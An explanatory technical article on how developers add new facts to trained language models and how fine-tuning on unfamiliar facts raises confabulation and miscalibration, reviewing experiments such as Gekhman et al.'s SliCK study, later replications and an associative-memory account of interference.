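# Adding new facts to a trained language model without making it confabulate

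## What updating a model's knowledge involves, and how it can make the model less honest

A large language model answers factual questions mostly from what it learned in training, so its answers can become outdated when companies are sold or courts reverse rulings after training ends. Retraining a model from scratch for each change would be slow and expensive, so developers add new facts to the existing model. A *new fact* is any fact the model could not state before the update, either because it became true after training ended or because the model did not learn it in training.

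Developers can add a new fact to a trained model in several ways, and each can make the model less honest. The model may invent answers, sound surer than its accuracy warrants, or give the new fact when a question is phrased one way and the old fact when it is phrased another. Honesty here refers only to the model's outputs, meaning what it states and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A model can score higher on a test after an update and still be less honest, for instance because it now guesses at questions it used to decline.

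### How facts get into a model, and where they stop

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous collection of documents and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the output, to make the token that came next more probable. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them individually. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" appears so often that the model learns to assign a high probability to "France" after "Paris is the capital of". A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its weights alone, with no text supplied.

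*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws on earlier experiments to estimate that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per weight. It cites Geva and colleagues (2021) for the finding that feed-forward layers, one of the two main kinds of component in these networks, act as key-value memories, in which a pattern in the text (the key) calls up associated content (the value).

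How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on repetition. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compared eight small models and found accuracy of about 77–84% on facts that occurred at least 1,024 times and only 15–19% on rarer ones. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a cleaner test, with invented facts inserted into the pretraining text at controlled rates. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling raised accuracy by about the same amount. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be predicted from anything else about them, so a model that has barely seen the date has little basis for getting it right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining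 should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Developers sometimes publish two dates. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation page for one of its models, lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both are June 2026 for that model. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the training data cutoff is July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025.

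Measured cutoffs can be more gradual still. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and US markets, sorted by the month in which each fact became public. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall with facts from October 2025 and levelled off only with those from June 2026. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell more abruptly, from 37.0% on facts from January 2025 to 27.2% on those from February. Random guessing would score 25%. These are hard questions in one field, and accuracy on other kinds of fact may decline over a different period. One likely reason for a gradual decline is that people keep writing about an event for months, so little has been written about the most recent events by the cutoff.

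Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that the example answers used in post-training teach a model when to answer, how much detail to give and how confident to sound, but also train it to state facts it may not know.

A model's tendency to answer is partly separate from what it knows. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before each reply began, they compared the model's strongest tendency to open with an answer against its strongest tendency to open with something like "I don't know". This comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the models carried some signal that an answer was missing. Yet it still favoured answering on an average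 of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. An update can therefore do harm by corrupting stored facts or by shifting the point at which the model declines to answer.

### An example: a new chief executive in March

Suppose a fictional company, Calder Instruments, replaces its chief executive, Joan Pike, with David Osei in March. The model's training data end the previous December. Someone questions the model in June, after the developer has updated it.

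| Question | What a consistent model should say |
|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Calder Instruments? | David Osei |
| Who held the post before him? | Joan Pike |
| Who was in charge in January of this year? | Joan Pike |
| How much did the company pay Pike when she left? (Nobody ever published the figure.) | That it does not know |

Before the update the model will probably answer "Joan Pike" to the question about the current head. The obvious repair, putting Osei's name wherever Pike's used to be, would fix that answer and break the next two. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, give a notation that shows why. They treat a fact such as "chief executive of Calder Instruments", written $\phi$, as a timeline of holders $h_i$, each with a start and an end date. The right answer at time $t$ is

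$$a^*(\phi, t) = h_i \quad \text{when} \quad t_{\text{start}}^{(i)} \le t < t_{\text{end}}^{(i)}.$$

The March announcement marks the end of Pike's time in charge and the start of Osei's, but it doesn't erase the fact that Pike was in charge before then. No document from before the cutoff can record who was in charge in January, so a model also has to make a small inference from the date of the change.

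The severance question tests whether the model makes up an answer when no update could have taught it the real one. Having learned a good deal about the handover, the model may produce a plausible sum.

### Routes for adding a fact

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model further on prompts paired with the answers it should give, such as "Who runs Calder Instruments?" with "David Osei". Developers use the same technique in post-training, so each pair also trains the habit of answering. Experiments have found that new facts in this kind of data can raise the error rate on other questions.

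**Continued pretraining** goes back to next-token prediction on plain documents. The developer would train the model on the press release, news reports and perhaps the annual report. Because one press release contains very little repetition, a variant called **synthetic document fine-tuning** uses another model to write many documents (interviews, trade-press articles, letters to shareholders) that all treat Osei's appointment as true.

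**Knowledge editing** is meant to replace one stored fact with another without ordinary training. An algorithm computes a change to selected weights so that the model completes "the chief executive of Calder Instruments is" with "Osei" instead of "Pike".

**Retrieval** does not change the weights. When a question arrives, a search system finds relevant text, here the press release, and places it in the model's input. The weights still favour Pike, so the model is likely to give the old answer if the search finds nothing useful.

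Developers can also combine routes or add safeguards such as *self-distillation*, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of an earlier or better-informed copy of itself.

### Confabulation and how to count it

A *confabulation* is a specific false answer that the model states as fact, whatever the cause. An update can produce confabulations about things the model used to get right and about things it never learned, and these two kinds need different tests.

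To test whether an update has damaged old knowledge, the tester needs questions that the model answered correctly before it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ask the model each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They keep the questions it gets right every time, leave some of these out of the training data, and ask them again after training. A fall in accuracy on these held-out questions measures *factual forgetting*, which is when later training makes a model lose answers it used to get right. A careful tester also records whether each lost answer was replaced by a false one or by "I don't know", because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

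For things the model cannot know, what counts is wrong answers against *abstentions*, meaning replies that decline to answer. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) sets out the bookkeeping. Of $N$ questions, let $C$ be the number of correct answers, $W$ the wrong ones and $A$ the abstentions. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+W}{N}, \qquad \text{wrong-answer rate} = \frac{W}{N}, \qquad \text{error among answers} = \frac{W}{C+W}.$$

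On purely unknowable questions, such as Pike's severance pay, $C$ should be close to zero and a good model abstains almost every time. Accuracy misleads on sets that mix knowable and unknowable questions. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly and decline 30, then after an update answer 55 correctly and 30 incorrectly and decline 15. Its accuracy rises by five percentage points, but its number of false answers rises by half.

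Something like this happens in released models. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on factual questions in 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. It gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, and slightly more wrong ones, so it declined to answer less often.

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring rewards guessing because it gives nothing for an abstention. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use an index that subtracts points for wrong answers and gives zero for abstentions, but a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. Looking at the separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions is therefore safer than relying on any single index. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best index score (54), Claude Fable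 5.1 has the best accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate.

### Overconfidence and calibration

A model is *overconfident* when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct. To measure confidence, a tester can ask the model for a number with each answer or use the probability that the model assigns to the answer. A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

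The usual summary is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort the $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence. For each group $b$, with $n_b$ answers, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Say a model gives 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
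|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.00 |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so it counts the underconfident bottom row as well as the overconfident top one. Mean confidence (69%) is higher than accuracy (61%), so the model is overconfident overall.

A model's confidence can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that attached 61% to each of these answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help its user tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Testers therefore also report *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, explain it as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which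 the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model in the table scores about 0.62, and the one that always reports 61% scores 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also describe how pooling answers from different versions of a model can hide miscalibration, which matters when testing an update. Suppose one version is right 50% of the time and a later version 70%, and both always report 60% confidence. Each has a calibration error of 0.1, but the error is zero when equal numbers of their answers are pooled. Pooling old facts with new ones could also hide miscalibration within a single model, if it were underconfident about the old facts and overconfident about the new ones.

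A model's confidence also doesn't reliably indicate whether a fact has gone out of date. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models, with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, on facts about heads of government, sports coaches, company owners and chairs. Detectors based on the models' uncertainty identified the facts that had since changed about as well as chance, with AUC values between 0.49 and 0.57. These are older models, but the result is consistent with the mechanism, since a model that stopped learning in December has nothing in its weights to make it less certain of the answer "Joan Pike".

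### Inconsistent beliefs

Here, a model has *inconsistent beliefs* when it gives answers that cannot all be true. The basic test is to rephrase a question and see how often the answer stays the same. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 30 paraphrases per question in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* and found that about ten were enough to separate errors that rephrasing can correct from those it can't.

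Testing with paraphrases alone can miss a good deal. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnamese administrative units whose changes in the 2025 reform they had demonstrably learned. With no date in the prompt, 12 models still gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time. The other four did so 6–70% of the time, and giving a post-reform date in the system prompt cut their rate to 0–38%. A tester who mentions neither the date nor the reform will therefore wrongly conclude that most of these models never learned of the reform, because they give the old answer by default. Mentioning the reform will lead the tester to conclude that the models are up to date, which overstates how well they will handle an old address typed in by a user.

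A thorough test therefore varies the context as well as the wording, and includes questions about what the new fact implies. For example, if David Osei runs Calder Instruments, then Joan Pike does not, and a letter to the company's chief executive should be addressed to Osei. A model that states that Osei runs the company but addresses the letter to Pike has learned little beyond the wording of the fact.

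### What different papers mean by "hallucination"

Most research on these problems uses the word "hallucination", but not always with the same meaning. Kaplan and colleagues use it narrowly, for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods in general, and Becker and colleagues for generated claims that contradict real-world facts. Under these broader definitions, a false claim can be a hallucination whether or not the model ever had the right answer.

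A method can eliminate hallucination in the narrow sense without reducing it in the broad sense. Suppose a model answered 900 old questions correctly before an update and still answers all 900 correctly afterwards. By the narrow definition, the update caused no hallucinations. But the model may still make up a figure for Pike's severance pay, and for every other unpublished figure it is asked about. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge this limit by distinguishing the errors they study from those that come from gaps in pretraining. A reader who sees only the claim that a method "reduces hallucinations" could easily miss this distinction.

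The confusion is widespread. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

Researchers also disagree about what "confabulation" means. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist however the question is rephrased. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) notes that other authors apply it to random inventions rather than persistent falsehoods, which is nearly the opposite. Elbadry and colleagues use it only when a model names someone who never held the post, and call an outdated name "stale recall". If a model still insists in June that Joan Pike runs Calder Instruments, however the question is put, it is confabulating by Kim's definition but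 not by Elbadry's. It is also confabulating in the ordinary sense of giving a false answer as though it knew it.

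## Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that contain new facts

The most direct way to teach a model that David Osei runs Calder Instruments is to fine-tune it on the question "Who runs Calder Instruments?" and its answer. Before anyone had measured the effect, several researchers suspected that fine-tuning on such pairs would also teach a model to make things up.

### The conjecture

Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, gave an early version of the argument. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate expert demonstrations, which is what supervised fine-tuning does. Gao's concern was a demonstrator who knows more than the model. Such a person seldom needs to ask for missing information, so the model learns to ask just as seldom. It then has to fill the gap with a guess. If $h$ stands for what only the demonstrator knows, a model that imitates the demonstrator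 produces the response $x$ with probability

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

This is equivalent to the model drawing a value of $h$ from its prior expectations and then acting as though it had observed that value. The model therefore states its guess with the expert's confidence, and nothing in the output marks it as a guess. Conversely, a model that has more information than its demonstrator learns to be underconfident.

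John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a lecture on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News published as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model's knowledge as a graph of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on a question about it teaches the model to retrieve the stored answer. But training on a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film teaches the model to answer even when the fact is missing from the graph. The people who write the training answers usually can't distinguish these cases because they don't know which facts the model has already learned. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would confabulate more for this reason.

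Goldberg (2023) restated Schulman's argument that month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. When a model is trained on an answer it doesn't know, it may memorise only that pair, which Goldberg considered harmless, or it may generalise from the pair and learn to invent answers. Goldberg's version makes it easier to see the argument's weak point, which is that it doesn't show how much of each happens.

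Commenters on Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that Schulman's picture assumes fine-tuning leaves stored facts unchanged, but training that updates all the weights could add the missing fact, as pretraining does. The second was that OpenAI's own paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had reported fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than before it. A fair test would therefore update all the weights and compare fine-tuned models that differ only in how many of their training answers were new.

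### Sorting facts by whether the model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran that test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not been post-trained. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions built from Wikidata facts, and covered 12 relations, such as "Where was [person] born?" and "What is the capital of [place]?"

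They first had to find out which answers the model already knew, and developed a procedure called SliCK for this. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples about the same relation. With each prompt they collected one *greedy* answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 16 *sampled* answers, in which it picks with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question. The shares of correct greedy and sampled answers place the fact in one of four categories:

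| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Example | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 2,464 |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 2,699 |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 1,856 |
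| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 3,462 |

The facts classified as Unknown seem mostly to have been new to the model. No fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer and four were correct but more or less specific than the reference.

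They considered using invented facts, which a model can't have seen, but decided against it because giving a real person a false birthplace might overwrite something the model knows instead of adding something it doesn't. Their experiment therefore tests adding facts the model lacks. The Calder case is harder because the old answer, Joan Pike, competes with the new one.

### What happened as the share of new facts rose

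Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 pairs each and varied the share of Unknown pairs from 0% to 100%, keeping the mix of relations constant. They updated all the weights for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), by which time the model reproduced every training answer. They also recorded results after 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on a separate development set was highest (*early stopping*).

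Accuracy on test questions fell as the share of Unknown pairs rose, however long the training lasted. But a set with more Unknown pairs has fewer Known ones to learn from, which could also lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the Unknown pairs from each set and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained with the Unknown pairs did clearly worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown pairs.

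The model learned Unknown pairs much more slowly than Known ones. At early stopping, it had learned most of the Known pairs but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, so the new facts had done little harm. Early stopping is therefore a good safeguard when training data contain new facts by accident, but it is of little use to a developer who wants the model to learn about David Osei.

The damage is clearest in runs that used a single category of training pair. The table gives percentage accuracy on the whole test set and on its HighlyKnown questions alone.

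| Training pairs | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, early stopping | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Training on Unknown pairs alone cut overall accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8%. Given the size of each category, that drop amounts to about 980 fewer correct answers on HighlyKnown questions and 440 fewer on MaybeKnown ones, offset by only about 200 more in the other two categories.

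Training on MaybeKnown pairs gave the best results. It raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% for HighlyKnown pairs, with almost no loss of accuracy on other test questions. Fine-tuning can evidently help a model use knowledge that it recalls unreliably.

### A formula for the damage

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight-line formula to the results from every epoch of their mixed runs. If $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown pairs that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set, then

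$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Learning a Known pair raises accuracy by about as much as learning an Unknown pair lowers it. For example, a model trained on a set that is half Known and half Unknown might, at early stopping, have learned all of the Known half and none of the Unknown half. The formula then gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%. Learning the Unknown half as well would lower this by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points.

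| 50/50 training set | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 epochs | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Fall | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |

The formula predicts the fall well, but both accuracy levels it predicts are 2.4 points too low. It does worse for the set made up entirely of Unknown pairs, where it predicts a fall of at most 8.3 points and the actual fall was 11.7.

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but this is less conclusive than it sounds because successive epochs of one run resemble each other, and many things change during training besides the number of Unknown pairs learned. The runs with the Unknown pairs removed are better evidence that the new facts lowered accuracy.

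### Questions about other relations

Accuracy also fell on relations that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues had set aside seven of these, including who owns a company, who wrote a book and who founded an organisation, and accuracy on them fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations used in training. Fitting the same formula to the seven relations gave smaller coefficients (+3.2 for Known pairs and −3.0 for Unknown), so learning the Unknown half of a 50/50 set would lower accuracy on them by about 1.5 points.

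Training a model on the locations of obscure places can therefore make it worse at saying who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support, as the conjecture predicted. Later work offers competing explanations.

### What the accuracy figures count

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy and used it to draw conclusions about hallucination, in the same narrow sense of the word as Kaplan and colleagues. No test fact appeared in the training data, so a question that was Unknown before training should stay unanswerable afterwards. A fine-tuned model that scores lower than another must therefore mostly have lost answers that the original model knew.

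In the 50/50 run, the model answered every test question both at early stopping and after 50 epochs, so the correct answers it lost became confabulations rather than abstentions. The 4.2-point drop in accuracy therefore corresponds to about 440 more false answers, though paraphrases may make this count slightly inexact.

But at early stopping, the model from the same run already answered about 6,000 of the 10,481 test questions falsely. None of its training pairs showed the model declining to answer, and a set of only Known facts wouldn't have shown that either. Gao and Schulman had predicted that a model would guess more when it lacked the answer. This experiment couldn't test that directly, because a model that answers every question can't guess more often. The experiment established that the model forgot facts, but it didn't test whether the model became overconfident, which was Gao's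 original concern. Later work on teaching models to say "I don't know" comes closer to testing the original prediction.

### Replication on newer models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, which left open whether others would behave the same way. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, two openly available model families. Gekhman co-authored this second study, so it wasn't a fully independent check. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown pairs covering four relations, and their main test used held-out HighlyKnown facts.

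In the smallest model, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within one or two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model took in the new facts, and levelled off once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the Unknown pairs, accuracy held steady at about 96%. The 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 and 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 ended at 85–86% with the new facts and 95–97% without them.

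Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less firmly. On MaybeKnown questions, it fell by about 21 points in the small model and 18 to 19 in the larger ones. A developer who tests only the facts a model knows best will therefore underestimate the drop.

Leaving out new facts doesn't protect everything the model already knows. In the small model, training on HighlyKnown pairs alone cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 15% to 4–5%, well below the 14% or so that remained after training with new facts. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, found losses among well-known facts too. After they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown pairs only, about 21% of the facts that had been HighlyKnown dropped to a lower category, compared with 14% for LLaMA3-8B. Some of these changes are due to chance, because SliCK relies on random prompts and gives slightly different results each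 time.

### When every fact of one kind is new

In these mixed training sets, each relation had both familiar and new facts. A real update may be more lopsided, such as one that adds 500 new chief executives and no familiar ones.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this case with 3,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They first continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of these people, leaving the other 1,000 new to the model. Of the 2,000, they set aside 1,000 for testing and used the rest as known facts in fine-tuning.

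Dang and colleagues trained a baseline model to answer questions about all four attributes using only known people. In each of four other runs, they used new people for the questions about one attribute and known people for the other three. The last column shows accuracy on real-world questions from EntityQuestions, where the baseline scored 19.9%.

| Attribute with new people | Accuracy on that attribute, baseline | Accuracy on that attribute, after the switch | Real-world questions, after the switch |
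|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the switched attribute fell by half or more, even though the test questions were about people the model had already learned about. Accuracy on the other three attributes never fell by more than about 3 points, probably because their training pairs were still about known people. Accuracy on the real-world questions, which lacked this protection, fell by 2 to 6 points.

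Dang and colleagues then varied how many of the pairs about one attribute were new, from 5% to 100%. When they kept the remaining known pairs, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only once new facts dominated. When they removed the known pairs, even a small number of new facts did severe damage. They concluded that a type of fact's overall unfamiliarity matters more than the share of new facts in the training data as a whole. The comparison doesn't fully separate the harm done by new facts from the loss of useful practice with known ones. A run with no pairs about that attribute would help. Either explanation gives developers a reason to include some familiar facts of the same kind.

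Real facts showed the same pattern, but more weakly. When four EntityQuestions relations replaced the fictional attributes, accuracy on the affected relation fell by 37% of its baseline value. Larger models weren't safer in the experiment with fictional people, where accuracy fell by 81% of its baseline value for Qwen3-8B and 74% for Qwen2.5-32B. Both had only one epoch of training at a lower learning rate, so the figures don't show that size makes the problem worse.

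These results also cast doubt on early stopping as a safeguard. In the small model, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by 52% of its baseline after one epoch, about as much as after 20. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a model trained only on Unknown pairs still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping. One possible reason for the difference is that the small model's knowledge of its fictional people was less secure, since it had just learned it from at most 50 rewordings of each biography. That would fit Kaplan and colleagues' finding that insecure knowledge degrades most.

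### Reasoning tasks and longer answers

Dang and colleagues also put new facts in reasoning problems. One task asked for every other letter in the first word of a person's major, and the training answer stated the major before working through the spelling. Training on this task with new people cut accuracy on the same task from 70.7% to 14.1%, but accuracy on other reasoning tasks hardly changed. Accuracy on direct questions about people changed more on average, but unevenly. For questions about majors, it was 29.7% in the baseline and between 15.7% and 35.5% after training, depending on which of the 12 reasoning tasks used new people. Worked solutions can therefore introduce new facts and reduce accuracy, even when nobody thinks of them as factual training data, but the effect on other tasks and questions is hard to predict.

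Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers that a program can mark. Gekhman and colleagues noted that the practical lessons still needed testing on longer text, where one answer may contain both right and wrong claims. They cited similar evidence from Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that a model became less factual when its fine-tuning data came from a model with access to retrieved documents, which probably introduced new facts.

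Kaplan and colleagues moved closer to ordinary use by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 2.6 points below where the model had started and 7.4 points below the highest level any of their runs reached. They still tested the model with short questions. They also didn't train a version with the new facts removed, so the new facts may not account for the whole loss.

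## Why learning new facts spoils answers about old ones

Fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks makes it answer some questions wrongly that it used to get right, and the best remedy depends on the cause. If the model has learned a bad habit, training it on a few examples of declining to answer might correct it. If the model lacks the capacity to store more facts, the developer needs a larger one. If learning new facts damages the model's recall of particular old ones, the developer has to protect those old facts during training.

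### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues treat these possibilities as competing explanations and work out what each predicts.

Under the *habit* explanation, which extends Schulman's conjecture, a model trained to answer regardless of what it knows gradually relies less on its knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues reason that, if this is right, any set of new facts should do similar damage, whatever the names in them look like.

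The *capacity* explanation is that a network can store only so many facts, so once it is nearly full, each new fact displaces an old one. If this is right, the damage should spread widely and grow with the number of new facts.

According to the *interference* explanation, networks represent similar things with similar patterns of internal activity, so a change that teaches the model about one town also changes what it outputs for other towns. Learning new facts should therefore mainly damage the model's answers about old facts with similar subjects.

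More than one of these could be true at once, and they could be responsible for different errors.

### Invented places and random identifiers

To tell the explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the countries of places that don't exist. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a real country at random and always asked which country it was in. The training sets ranged from a thousand to a million facts, and the model learned all of them. The researchers then measured how far accuracy on held-out real facts had fallen from its peak.

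Learning about a million places with name-like names lowered the model's accuracy on old facts by 39 percentage points. With random identifiers instead of names, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every size. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels made little difference. A million name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers lowered it by about 4.

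These results are hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation, since a million identifiers should need about as much room as a million names. A rough calculation also suggests that the new facts need little room. Picking one country out of 200 takes less than 8 bits, so the answers to a million questions take about 8 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, the low end of the estimate given earlier, a model of this size could hold 3 billion bits. Even if pretraining had filled it completely, the new answers would displace less than 0.3% of its contents. The model also needs some storage to tell the places apart, but not nearly enough to explain a loss of 39 points. Capacity could still matter for a much smaller model or a much larger update.

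Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representations of each kind resembled those of real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts about each kind.

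| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss is greater when the similarity is higher, and the similarity existed before training began. The similarity figures come from the last layer, but the order was the same at every layer except the earliest.

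Fine-tuning also moved the model's representations of real places. In the first epoch they shifted by about 5% (in cosine distance, at a middle layer) whichever kind of name the model was learning, probably because it was learning the question format. The shift stopped there for random identifiers but grew to about 11% for name-like ones. The real places also moved relative to one another, and on average they became less similar to the invented ones, so invented places like Bergadena displaced real ones like Milan more than they merged with them.

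### Bergadena, Greece and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as an *associative memory*, a matrix that returns an answer when multiplied by a representation of the subject. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, the memory is a sum with one term per fact:

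$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top.$$

To find Milan's country, the model multiplies $W$ by Milan's key and compares the result with each answer vector, which gives country $y$ the score

$$s_y(\text{Milan}) = u_y^\top W\,k_{\text{Milan}}.$$

A model stores facts about far more subjects than its vectors have dimensions, so the keys can't all be perpendicular. Because they overlap, looking up Milan retrieves a little of the other entries along with Milan's own. The model still answers "Italy" as long as Italy has the highest score.

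Now train the model on one new fact, that Bergadena is in Greece. Let $p_y$ be the probability it currently gives to country $y$ for Bergadena. A step of ordinary training raises Greece's score in proportion to $1-p_{\text{Greece}}$ and lowers every other country's score in proportion to its own probability. With learning rate $\eta$, the memory changes by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top, \qquad \bar u = \sum_y p_y u_y.$$

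This step changes Milan's score for country $y$ by

$$u_y^\top \Delta W\,k_{\text{Milan}} = \eta\;u_y^\top(u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u)\;\rho, \qquad \rho = k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top k_{\text{Milan}}.$$

Milan enters this expression only through $\rho$, the overlap between its key and Bergadena's.

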